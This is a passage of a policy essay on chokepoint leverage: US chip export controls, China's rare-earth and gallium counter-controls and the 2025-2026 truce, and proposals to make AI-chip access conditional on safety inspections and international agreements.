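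Europe went ahead with Galileo even after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, which suggests that the use of leverage is not all that drives countries away. Industrial benefits help explain Europe's decision. If building the alternative in the earlier illustration also brought the country 30 a year in jobs and technology, the risk needed to justify building it would fall from 12.5 to 5 per cent. With benefits of 50 a year, the alternative would cover its cost even if there were no risk.

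*Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that allies will duplicate a capability controlled by one state because that state's assurances are never fully credible. It puts the combined cost of Galileo, China's BeiDou and the revival of Russia's GLONASS at tens of billions of dollars. So restraint doesn't always prevent duplication. Restraint may still have limited how far Europe went, because Europeans kept using GPS alongside Galileo, and many phones now use both.

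China's effort to replace foreign chips also began before the controls that people usually blame for it. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and issued its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" in May 2015. Ding and Dafoe note that the plan gave priority to ten strategic industries. They also list integrated circuits as a case of risky dependence from 1980 onwards, so the reason for concern long predated both policies.

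The United States had used this leverage before the broad controls of October 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, which soon had to halt its main operations. The department lifted the ban that July after a settlement. Restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019. A simple comparison of China before and after 2022 is therefore misleading, because both the plans and the first cut-offs came earlier.

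Chinese science shows a similar long trend. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers by matching technical phrases. In 2000, Chinese researchers had produced 1 per cent of the science behind Chinese patents and American researchers 32 per cent. By 2025 the Chinese share was 26 per cent and the American share 17 per cent. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, a year before the broad chip controls.

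The change partly reflects Chinese scientists introducing ideas of their own rather than repeating foreign ones. Among phrases less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in Chinese work rose from 7 to 46 per cent over the same period. Among older phrases, it was still 3 per cent in 2025, compared with 41 per cent for the United States.

This is weak evidence of whether China can do without foreign machines, since a company may understand the science of lithography and still be unable to build the equipment. But it shows how easily a researcher could credit the controls with growth in self-reliance that was already under way.

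### Selling to keep China dependent, or denying chips now

If leverage comes from dependence, a government might do better to sell more chips than to withhold them. The general version of Clayton and colleagues' model includes a formal case for this. A country with market power would normally charge more for its exports, but a hegemon may sell them cheaply to discourage other countries from making their own. Clayton and colleagues give Chinese manufacturing as an example. The same reasoning supports selling H200s to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software.

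*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites CSIS researchers who warn that export controls may lead Chinese companies to design American parts out of their products, which would cost American companies revenue they need for research. But it also cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found the controls had not harmed innovation. The loss of research revenue is therefore a reasonable worry for the future, but the damage is not yet visible in the data.

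The case for selling is weakest where the buyer already expects a cut-off. In the illustration, a discount that raises the hub's value from 100 to 110 raises the risk of a cut-off at which a country would leave from 12.5 to 15 per cent. That might be enough to keep an undecided bystander. But a country that put its risk at 30 per cent would leave unless the hub were worth at least 170. China is probably much closer to that position after what happened to ZTE and Huawei.

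China's government has also held back imports of H200s that Chinese companies wanted to buy. Governments that expect coercion behave roughly this way in Clayton and colleagues' model, discouraging their companies from using the hegemon's product because it is good enough to make them dependent on it. American sellers can't change this much by cutting prices.

Selling chips also creates less leverage than renting them out, because a provider can still cut off a renter. Yet the United States eased sales of the H200 in January 2026 and restricted rentals that November. These changes seem unlikely to preserve dependence, although officials can still approve individual rentals.

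The argument for denial is about timing. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to matter most may accept faster erosion later in exchange for a longer lead now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a formula for how long a follower takes to close a gap:

*T* = ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ*

*G* is the size of the gap and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. *δ* is the rate of diffusion, or how quickly the follower closes the remaining gap by learning from the leader.

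Suppose the follower would need 12 months to close the gap through its own research alone (*G* = 12, *a* = 1), and diffusion closes a further 5 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower then catches up in 9.4 months. If chip controls halve the speed of its own research, it takes 15.8 months. If diffusion is halved instead, for example by making the leader's models harder to copy, it takes 10.5 months. With these invented numbers, denying compute delays the follower by about six months, and restricting diffusion delays it by about one.

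This simple version assumes that the follower's research speed stays constant. If the controls also lead the follower to build its own chip industry, its research slows at first and speeds up later, so the leader loses some of the time it gained. Denial then makes sense only if the leader can do something useful with the extra months before the follower's research speeds up.

The evidence favours denying China chips over selling them to keep it dependent. Beijing was committed to replacing foreign chips long before 2022, so continued sales would probably slow its programme only a little, whereas every chip sold adds to China's compute immediately. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil have no such programme and no realistic prospect of one soon. Steady sales to these countries under predictable rules probably preserve more leverage than restrictions do, because their governments have not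 yet decided that ending their dependence is worth it.

### Evidence that would separate controls from earlier plans

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, so the most practical substitute is to compare products that the United States restricted with similar products that it didn't. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose over five years from 10 to 30 per cent for restricted chipmaking tools and from 15 to 27 per cent for unrestricted ones. Subtracting the 12-point gain in unrestricted tools gives an estimated effect of 8 percentage points for the controls, rather than the full 20-point gain in restricted tools.

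This calculation assumes that both groups would have grown equally fast without the controls. To check that, researchers would need several years of data from before the ZTE ban of 2018, not just from before 2022. The most useful records would show which tools each factory bought and from whom, and how much each company spent on research for each product. Researchers would also need to know how much money state funds had promised each company, and when, because money committed in 2015 can't be a response to a rule announced in 2022.

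The controls took effect at different times, which also helps test whether they caused the spending on Chinese chips. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022 but high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024. If the controls were the main cause, spending on Chinese high-bandwidth memory should have jumped later than spending on Chinese processors, although companies that expected the memory rule may have acted early.

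Electric vehicles offer another comparison, because Made in China 2025 included them but they have not faced a cut-off of foreign technology comparable to the one in chips. If Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones as quickly in electric vehicles as in chips, after allowing for how much harder chips are to make, the plan would explain more of the shift to Chinese chip suppliers than the controls do.

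Even good data would leave some doubt, because American officials did not choose what to restrict at random. They chose technologies that they considered important and in which China was behind, and Beijing probably had its own reasons to spend more on the same ones. The controls may also have alarmed companies that make unrestricted products. If those companies sped up their plans because they feared their products would be restricted next, subtracting their growth would remove part of the effect researchers were trying to measure and understate how much leverage the United States had lost.

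## When the target controls a chokepoint of its own

China can answer chip controls by restricting the minerals it refines, which factories in the United States and allied countries need. This is counter-coercion, in which a target responds to pressure in one network by using another network whose hub it controls. Iran had no payment network that American banks depended on, so it could only look for ways around the dollar.

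Iran had a chokepoint outside finance, the Strait of Hormuz, but had to attack ships to close it, whereas China's commerce ministry can restrict supplies of rare earths and gallium just by withholding export licences. China mines 70 per cent of the world's rare earths, processes 90 per cent and makes 93 per cent of rare earth magnets, according to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026). It also produces 99 per cent of the world's new gallium, a metal used in radar and in power equipment for data centres.

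### How Japan coped in 2010

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Chinese exports of rare earths to Japan then stalled. China denied ordering an embargo, and the political scientist Iain Johnston doubted there was one, because Japanese customs data showed no obvious pattern. Gholz and Hughes (2021) conclude in *Market structure and economic sanctions* that China did try to interrupt the supply.

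They chose the episode because it should have been close to a best case for economic pressure. China dominated production, and Japanese manufacturers were major buyers. Yet the cut-off did little harm. One Japanese company, Santoku, had stored a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste. Its customers asked it to build up a second year's supply instead of using the first, so they were probably more worried about the future than short of material. Smuggling may also have helped, since part of one small ship's cargo could meet much of Japan's demand. Magnet makers also learned to use less dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat.

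Gholz and Hughes argue that how much damage a cut-off does depends on how concentrated both sellers and buyers are, and on how easily buyers can change what they use, so judging a supplier by market share alone overstates its power. China resumed exports after Japan released the captain, so it may have got what it immediately demanded, but it did not gain the islands. Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that Beijing may never have fully committed to the embargo, which would make the episode a weaker test.

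### From the minerals ban to the truce

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. The next day, China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also barred, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the minerals ban as retaliation, and the timing strongly supports that.

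On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets to any country. Some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets. Evenett notes that Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan and that carmakers in India cut output, though neither country had started the dispute.

A deal in June was meant to restore supplies of rare earths. In return, the United States agreed to admit Chinese students to its universities, reversing a policy it had announced a week earlier, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. In July it also lifted its recent restrictions on chip design software. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman see the June deal as the start of a period in which other powers do to the United States what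 it has long done to them.

The next round began on 30 September, when the Commerce Department published its affiliates rule. The rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least half. A supplier owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be restricted too. Evenett reports that the rule would have added thousands of Chinese groups to the blacklist. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that suspending it would mean only 245 fewer licence applications a year, perhaps because most exporters would stop selling to such companies instead of applying.

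On 9 October China announced a counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. From 1 December, foreign companies would need Chinese approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnets' value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese technology. China would refuse most applications for military users and review applications for chip uses case by case. Trump responded by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

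Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a one-year truce near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls and the December 2024 ban on gallium and other minerals, and promised general licences for rare earths. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and lowered some tariffs. Official documents confirm most of these steps. The Wire China (2025) also reports that the rare earth restrictions forced Washington to delay the rule. This is an inference about motives, but a strong one, because the administration had introduced the rule only a month earlier.

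China was in a stronger position than in 2010. It now had a licensing system, so officials could see who would use the material and refuse particular buyers. The licences also covered heavy rare earths, which are harder to replace. No company outside China produced commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide until the Australian company Lynas did so in Malaysia in May 2025, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Japan had begun investing in alternative suppliers, including Lynas, in 2011, so this substitute took about 14 years to develop.

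China's demand was also easier to meet, since Washington could postpone a rule far more easily than Tokyo could give up islands. The October controls might have made it harder to obtain Chinese rare earths through third countries, but they never took effect, so nobody knows whether China could have enforced them.

### What the truce delivered

Chinese magnet exports to other countries recovered much better than those to the United States. Evenett compared exports in the six months after the truce with the average for the same months in the previous four years. Total exports were 25 per cent higher and those to the EU 36 per cent higher, but those to the United States were 9 per cent lower. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported that magnet shipments to the United States in August 2026 were 13 per cent lower than a year earlier.

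Supplies of some raw materials fell much further. CSIS found that China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium, which protects jet engine parts from heat, in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons in the eight months after. A year after the truce, American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 per cent below their pre-restriction level, according to a later CSIS analysis reported in Newsroom America's *CSIS: U.S. Rare Earth Imports Still Nearly 75% Below Pre-Restriction Levels* (2026). That analysis named Japan as the other country that the controls hit hardest, whereas Evenett found Japan's magnet supplies 50 per cent above average. Evenett's data leave out rare earth oxides and compounds, which may explain part of the disagreement.

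Very little gallium reached the United States. Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, report that the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, while the price inside China held steady. One producer of gallium-based chip materials had received export permits for most customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons for the shortage: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to help Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep leverage. The producer's experience suggests that a backlog alone doesn't explain the shortage, but it doesn't show which of the other reasons matters most.

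Three sources cited in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Smith, 2026) said some Chinese suppliers declined American orders because they feared repercussions from Beijing. If the sources are right, this is the same over-compliance that kept European banks out of Iran.

The two governments may also have understood the truce differently. The White House announced the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023, but China suspended only its ban and kept its licensing system. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* points out that after Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, Washington no longer referred to a promise to eliminate the controls.

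### China's response to the November 2026 rule

On 9 November 2026 the US and Chinese governments extended parts of their truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended through 10 January 2027. China also extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

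A week later, the United States issued its rule on chips for overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China had a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

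Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The ban on exports to American military users, which the truce had never covered, stayed in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

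| Measure | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
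| Wider Chinese rare earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US rule on chips for overseas data centres | November 2026 | In force |

China's reasons for waiting are less clear than its decisions. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message. Trump had just backed the return of Jensen Huang, who supports chip sales to China, as Nvidia's chief executive. The newspaper found no evidence linking the two events.

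The rule's timetable may be a simpler explanation. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so Beijing can see how strictly American officials apply the rule before deciding how to respond.

### Whether chips or rare earths are the more durable weapon

Camba predicts that American chip controls will outlast China's rare earth controls. High prices lead governments to pay for new mines and refineries, and the separation methods are decades old and available outside China. Camba also expects a Chinese ban to raise prices inside China and hurt its own manufacturers. By contrast, each new generation of American chips renews the gap China has to close. The Prospect Foundation also argues that China's leverage is already declining.

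Events since then have weakened part of this argument. China sent more magnets to Europe and fewer to the United States, and gallium became much more expensive abroad but not in China. The controls therefore look more precise, and less damaging to China, than Camba expected.

Replacing Chinese refineries will also be slow. The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, about a third of what it used, and bought 71 per cent of its imports from China. CSIS expects new projects to meet much of American military demand by the end of the decade but is less sure about civilian demand, especially for heavy rare earths. *China’s rare earth grip persists despite Trump-Xi summit, BMI says* quotes analysts who also expect China's hold on rare earths to last.

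The main American rare earth mine could now survive a collapse in prices. Prices collapsed after the 2010 episode, and the mine's owner at the time went bankrupt in 2015. The US government has since guaranteed the current owner, MP Materials, $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price fell to $60, the government would pay the other $50.

Stockpiles could protect buyers sooner than new mines. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, so even at the record price a year's supply would cost less than $1.85 billion. The United States has a $12 billion programme to stockpile minerals, but it can't store what China doesn't sell. This gives Beijing a reason to keep shipments low during a truce, though no public evidence shows that this is its motive.

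The two weapons probably differ more in how fast they work than in how long they last. A carmaker with a week's stock of magnets may have to stop production almost at once, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it has for years. Camba expects new refining projects, if they go to plan, to weaken China's advantage substantially by the early 2030s. China may have its own EUV lithography machine by then, so neither government can safely assume that the other's chokepoint will disappear first.

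### Whether mutual chokepoints produce restraint

Suppose a new chip control would benefit the United States by 30 units, and Chinese retaliation would harm it by 50. With these invented numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 60 per cent likely (30 ÷ 50). If new mines and stockpiles reduce the harm from retaliation to 25, the control is worth imposing even if retaliation is certain.

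CSIS concludes that China's rare earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own economic tools. The suspension of the affiliates rule is the best evidence, and China's extension of its minerals pause suggests that China is restrained too. But the United States still issued the November rule, so fear of retaliation has not prevented every new control.

Restraint is fragile partly because the terms are vague. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals. Each side now accuses the other of falling short. Beijing objects to the November rule, while the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said on 20 November that rare earth shipments had to increase before Washington would consider extending the pact beyond 10 January (EconoTimes,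 *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). Trade data can't easily settle the dispute, because low shipments may reflect refused licences, slow officials or weak demand.

If neither government acts by 10 January, the affiliates rule and China's wider rare earth controls will both return. Progress on substitutes could also break the truce later, because the side that becomes less dependent would have less to fear from retaliation, and the other would have a reason to use its leverage before it fades. CSIS considers it highly likely that China would cut off rare earths to the United States and its allies in a conflict over Taiwan, since weakening their armed forces would then matter more to Beijing than preserving trade.

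## Using compute leverage to secure AI safety

Governments have so far used control of AI chips mainly to slow a rival, bargain over trade or raise revenue. They could also use it to make AI safer by keeping dangerous abilities from certain actors, allowing chip sales only to buyers who follow safety rules, or enforcing an agreement between rivals.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from certain actors

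*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep compute from terrorists and small hostile states, who might use AI to design biological weapons or attack power grids. It relies on deterrence against rival superpowers.

Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Companies with good records could skip the licence if they reported every later sale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with its declared stock, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Chips would also check their own location and need regular authorisation to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

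Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that inspectors could probably rely on random audits instead of checking every chip, because training a leading model takes so many chips. If 2 per cent of a million registered chips were missing and inspectors looked for 200 chosen at random, the chance of finding all 200 in place would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. But inspectors would need a complete register and access to every building where the chips are registered.

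Denying a target compute works only if the dangerous activity takes more compute than the target can get some other way. That condition is plausible for training a leading model but not for running one, and some military uses need even less compute. *The LLM Mirage* describes Ukrainian forces running models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also want developers to protect model weights and governments to agree not to allow the release of models with an expert virologist's skills.

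Financial sanctions have been better at taking resources from targets than at changing their policies, which favours using compute controls to deny chips rather than to force policy changes. But sanctions can still work when targets partly evade them, and chip controls may not. A government that loses 90 per cent of its oil income is much poorer, even if it earns the rest by smuggling. Keeping 90 per cent of chips from a terrorist group achieves nothing if the other 10 per cent are enough for an attack.

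### Making access depend on safety rules

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety rules and check whether countries followed them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that passed, and a country that failed could regain access by complying. The first step would be a register of chip transfers, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from just six companies.

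*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related proposal to give buyers wider access to chips with built-in controls. It describes persuading countries to adopt these chips as harder than building them, and suggests subsidised trials in health systems, schools and farm advice services. These sectors are politically easy places to start, but nobody is likely to train a dangerous model there.

Conditional access works only if the buyer wants the chips enough to accept the rules and cannot get comparable chips from another supplier without those rules. The seller must also be able to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion and block equivalent cloud services, but do not provide these abilities.

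Banks' behaviour suggests which buyers would accept safety conditions on chips. Turkish banks dropped Russia's Mir cards because they did much more business in dollars than with Russia. Malaysia and the Gulf states are in a similar position with chips, but China is not because it has its own chipmakers and already expects to lose access.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could anger countries left outside it, as the nuclear treaty has. When Belfield wrote, most assessments found little diversion, but Epoch AI has since estimated that diverted chips make up about a third of China's compute. *The LLM Mirage* objects that compute limits sort countries by wealth and alliances instead of by the danger they pose. Poorer countries can end up dependent on foreign AI services, while the surveillance systems that threaten their citizens need too little compute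 to fall under the limits.

### The terms for the United Arab Emirates

The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, though none concern safety. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets approved buyers there import advanced chips without a licence.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Access to advanced chips | Time limit |
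|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None stated |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | No licence needed | Expires 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None stated |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless officials approve them | Set case by case |

If G42 and Core42 do not become American companies by the April deadline, they must apply to keep their approval. For new applicants, the commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The published standard is a case-by-case assessment of American security and foreign policy interests that also considers the applicant's record of compliance.

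The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the terms by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its controls on sensitive goods. The terms restrict who may receive the chips, but they don't require anyone to test a model or report a large training run. They show that a rich country will accept detailed American conditions in return for chips, so the United States could probably have asked for safety measures too. Pressing two foreign companies to become American also makes it harder to present such conditions as neutral rules.

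### Enforcing an agreement between rivals

If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous training, each would need to be able to detect the other's violations in time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and suggest making it more stable with inspections and off-switches that the rivals control jointly.

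*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, where several governments must sign any change to the rules. A government might hide chips and claim to have lost them. If every chip needed an operating licence, the other governments could deny one to the missing chips. A worse possibility is that one government finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign any change, leaving only the other governments bound by the agreement.

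The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar imbalance. If Iran broke it, the other parties could restore sanctions, as they did in 2025. When the United States left in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to punish it. An agreement on compute would therefore need a way to penalize the country that controls the chips if that country broke it. China could do this by withholding rare earths, as long as the United States still needed them.

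American controls also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips unless China adopted similar controls. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would follow if the United States guarded its chips like nuclear material. They cite the American programme that helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. That precedent suggests the two governments could cooperate to keep chips from terrorists, which both want. It is weaker evidence that either would limit its own most advanced AI projects.

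### Making compliance worthwhile

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off complying. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if it comes with the implied promise "And if you stop I won't".

Suppose a country values access to chips at 100, and values the money and secrets it would lose by accepting safety inspections at 30. It sees a 90 per cent chance of being cut off from chips if it refuses inspections and a 10 per cent chance if it accepts. Accepting reduces its expected loss from a cutoff by 80, which is more than 30, so it agrees. If it thinks it would still have a 70 per cent chance of being cut off after accepting, the reduction is only 20, and it refuses. Doubling the value of the chips would raise that reduction to 40, so it would accept. But if the country expects the same chance of a cutoff either way, it will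 refuse however valuable the chips are.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. They tested this by asking a representative sample of Americans to react to an imaginary dispute with China. When China was described as stronger, people took its threats more seriously but trusted its assurances less. A history of restraint made the assurances more credible. Governments may not react as survey respondents do, but the result suggests that the United States can't make its promises of restraint more believable by tightening its control over chips.

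*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a 2025 book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, identifies three reasons targets of coercion expect to be punished even if they comply. All three would affect an American offer to sell China chips in return for safety inspections.

When a coercing state ties several demands to the same punishment, its target may doubt that meeting one demand will bring relief. South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. China might likewise expect that if it accepted inspections, it would still lose the chips in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The United States could reduce this fear by specifying which restriction it would lift in return for inspections and keeping that restriction out of other negotiations.

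Someone outside the administration that negotiates a deal may also carry out the punishment. Before Iran accepted the 2015 agreement, Congress had passed a law defining its role in sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against air strikes. In a deal over chips, Congress could pass stricter controls or a new president could cancel the agreement. Even an administration that intends to keep its promise might be unable to deliver the benefit, just as lifting sanctions on Iran didn't bring back European banks.

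Complying can also reveal information that leads to new demands. Saddam Hussein's government tried not to disclose more about its weapons than it thought inspectors already knew. Inspectors in Chinese data centres might find smuggled chips or military projects. They would also learn which buildings mattered most, which would help a government plan sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose both inspections and threats of sabotage, but inspections are harder to accept from a rival that threatens to attack the sites it inspects.

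In 2003, the United States and Britain eased a similar fear in Libya by privately sharing what they already knew about its nuclear suppliers. Muammar Qaddafi gave up the weapons programme, but in 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Pauly notes that Iran still made its nuclear deal four years later, so a bad precedent makes assurances harder but not impossible. The United States could likewise tell China which smuggled chips it already knows about and promise not to punish owners who declare them.

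Delivering chips in instalments would reduce the trust each side needs. If the United States delivered 100,000 chips after each successful quarterly inspection, China would risk only one quarter's inspections without receiving chips in return, and the United States would risk only 100,000 chips. Renting out compute would give the United States more control but give China less assurance.

### Safety demands from a rival

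Washington has used the same chips in trade talks and taken a share of the revenue from selling them. *The LLM Mirage* argues that officials never clearly defined the harm the controls were meant to prevent, which let their purpose drift towards industrial and diplomatic bargaining. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to suspect that a safety demand from the Commerce Department is another attempt to hold China back.

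Imposing the same rules at home can make the demand more believable. Suppose the official initially thinks safety and rivalry are equally likely motives. Suppose also that a government concerned with safety has a 90 per cent chance of applying the rules to its own companies, and one concerned with rivalry only a 20 per cent chance. If the United States applies the rules at home, the official should raise the probability that safety is the motive to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If it exempts its own companies, the probability falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. Belfield's plan starts with domestic regulation, so it makes a safety motive more believable. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made one less believable because it restricted only foreigners.

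Supporters of using compute leverage for safety can reply that a government saving its leverage for later may have little left when it needs it, because China is making more chips and better algorithms are reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Belfield adds that the United States will keep its chip controls anyway, and that a safety agreement would at least offer China a way to get them loosened.

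This reply is convincing where a control already exists, because adding a safety condition then has little downside. It is a weaker reason to restrict countries that have not yet started looking for other suppliers, because restraint preserves more leverage there. It also counts against using chips to win trade concessions, because once the United States has sold a chip in return for a tariff cut, it can't offer that chip in exchange for an inspection.

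### Power over allies, companies and opponents

A government that can stop a dangerous training run can use the same power against people who endanger nobody. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, and *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that they had no contractual remedy. Officials can also favour companies quietly. The eight American companies approved for the Emirates a month later include OpenAI, Google and xAI but not Anthropic. Anthropic may not have asked, but officials did not explain in the rule how they chose the companies.

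The danger at home may be greater, because the United States has more AI compute than any other country. If every large data centre needed a permit that had to be renewed, a president could threaten to withhold renewal from a cloud company that served an opposition campaign or a newspaper critical of the government. The company might drop the customer without a formal order, just as banks refuse some lawful customers to avoid a possible penalty.

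*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes rules built into every chip from licences, which an authority could use to restrict particular users arbitrarily. It also describes a compromise in which whoever owns the system's supporting servers has some control over where chips can run but can't single out individual chips. A government could then enforce a ban on a region, but not punish one company within it.

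Chatham House proposes dividing control among like-minded countries so that no single actor controls every layer of an AI system. That would make abuse harder, but it would also give each country a chance to block a justified shutdown.

### Comparing the safeguards

The order against Anthropic provides a rough test of six possible safeguards.

| Safeguard | Abuse it limits | Main weakness | Likely effect in June 2026 |
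|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Secret or political reasons | Officials can make them vague | Anthropic and allies would have known what had to change |
| Court review | Orders without a legal basis | Slow, and restricted by US export law | Small, since the controls lasted 18 days |
| Narrow triggers | Use for trade or punishment | May miss unforeseen dangers | Could have prevented the order, since other models could do much the same |
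| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that become permanent | Officials can renew them | Small, unless the limit was a few days |
| Several keyholders | One government acting alone | Deadlock | Allies could have objected before losing access |
| International custody | Control by one country | Strong states can pressure the custodian | Depends on the custodian's independence |

Courts have less power to review export controls than most other American regulations. The Emirates rule took effect without public comment because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedures. The same section also excludes ordinary judicial review, which leaves challengers mainly with constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers.

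Expiry dates protect people from a restriction but can make access less secure when they apply to approvals. If a shutdown order lapses after ten days, officials must justify it again to extend it. When an import approval like G42's lapses, officials get another chance to make demands. It is safer for restrictions to expire automatically and for access to continue unless officials show a reason to end it.

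Published criteria and narrow triggers are the best place to start, because the United States could adopt both without giving another government a veto. They would also make US assurances more credible, since a target could see what would end the pressure. But a president can rewrite the criteria, so they protect allies less than shared control would. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that smaller countries also negotiate guarantees of access.

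*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international council, convened by the G7, the OECD or the UN, to set the terms of chip exports. Violators could face fines or lose access to suppliers. National governments would still enforce the rules, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Without its own means of enforcement, the council would probably do little to restrain the United States.

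### How far neutrality protected Swift

Swift is a useful precedent for international custody because it describes itself as neutral and belongs to the institutions that use it. Governments were still able to control it, even though shared ownership kept any single bank from doing so.

Ownership of SWIFT and influence over it are unequal. *SWIFT* (2025), an academic study of the organisation, notes that most members own a tiny share and that board seats depend partly on how much a country's banks use the network. Large, mostly Western banks therefore have the most influence.

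Central bank oversight doesn't fill the gap, because it mainly concerns whether the system is secure and reliable. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, by the National Bank of Belgium's head of Swift oversight, lists five expectations on subjects such as information security and technology planning. None concerns who may use the network. Swift lists the central banks of China and Russia as members of a wider oversight forum created in 2012, but the EU still ordered Swift to disconnect Russian banks in 2022.

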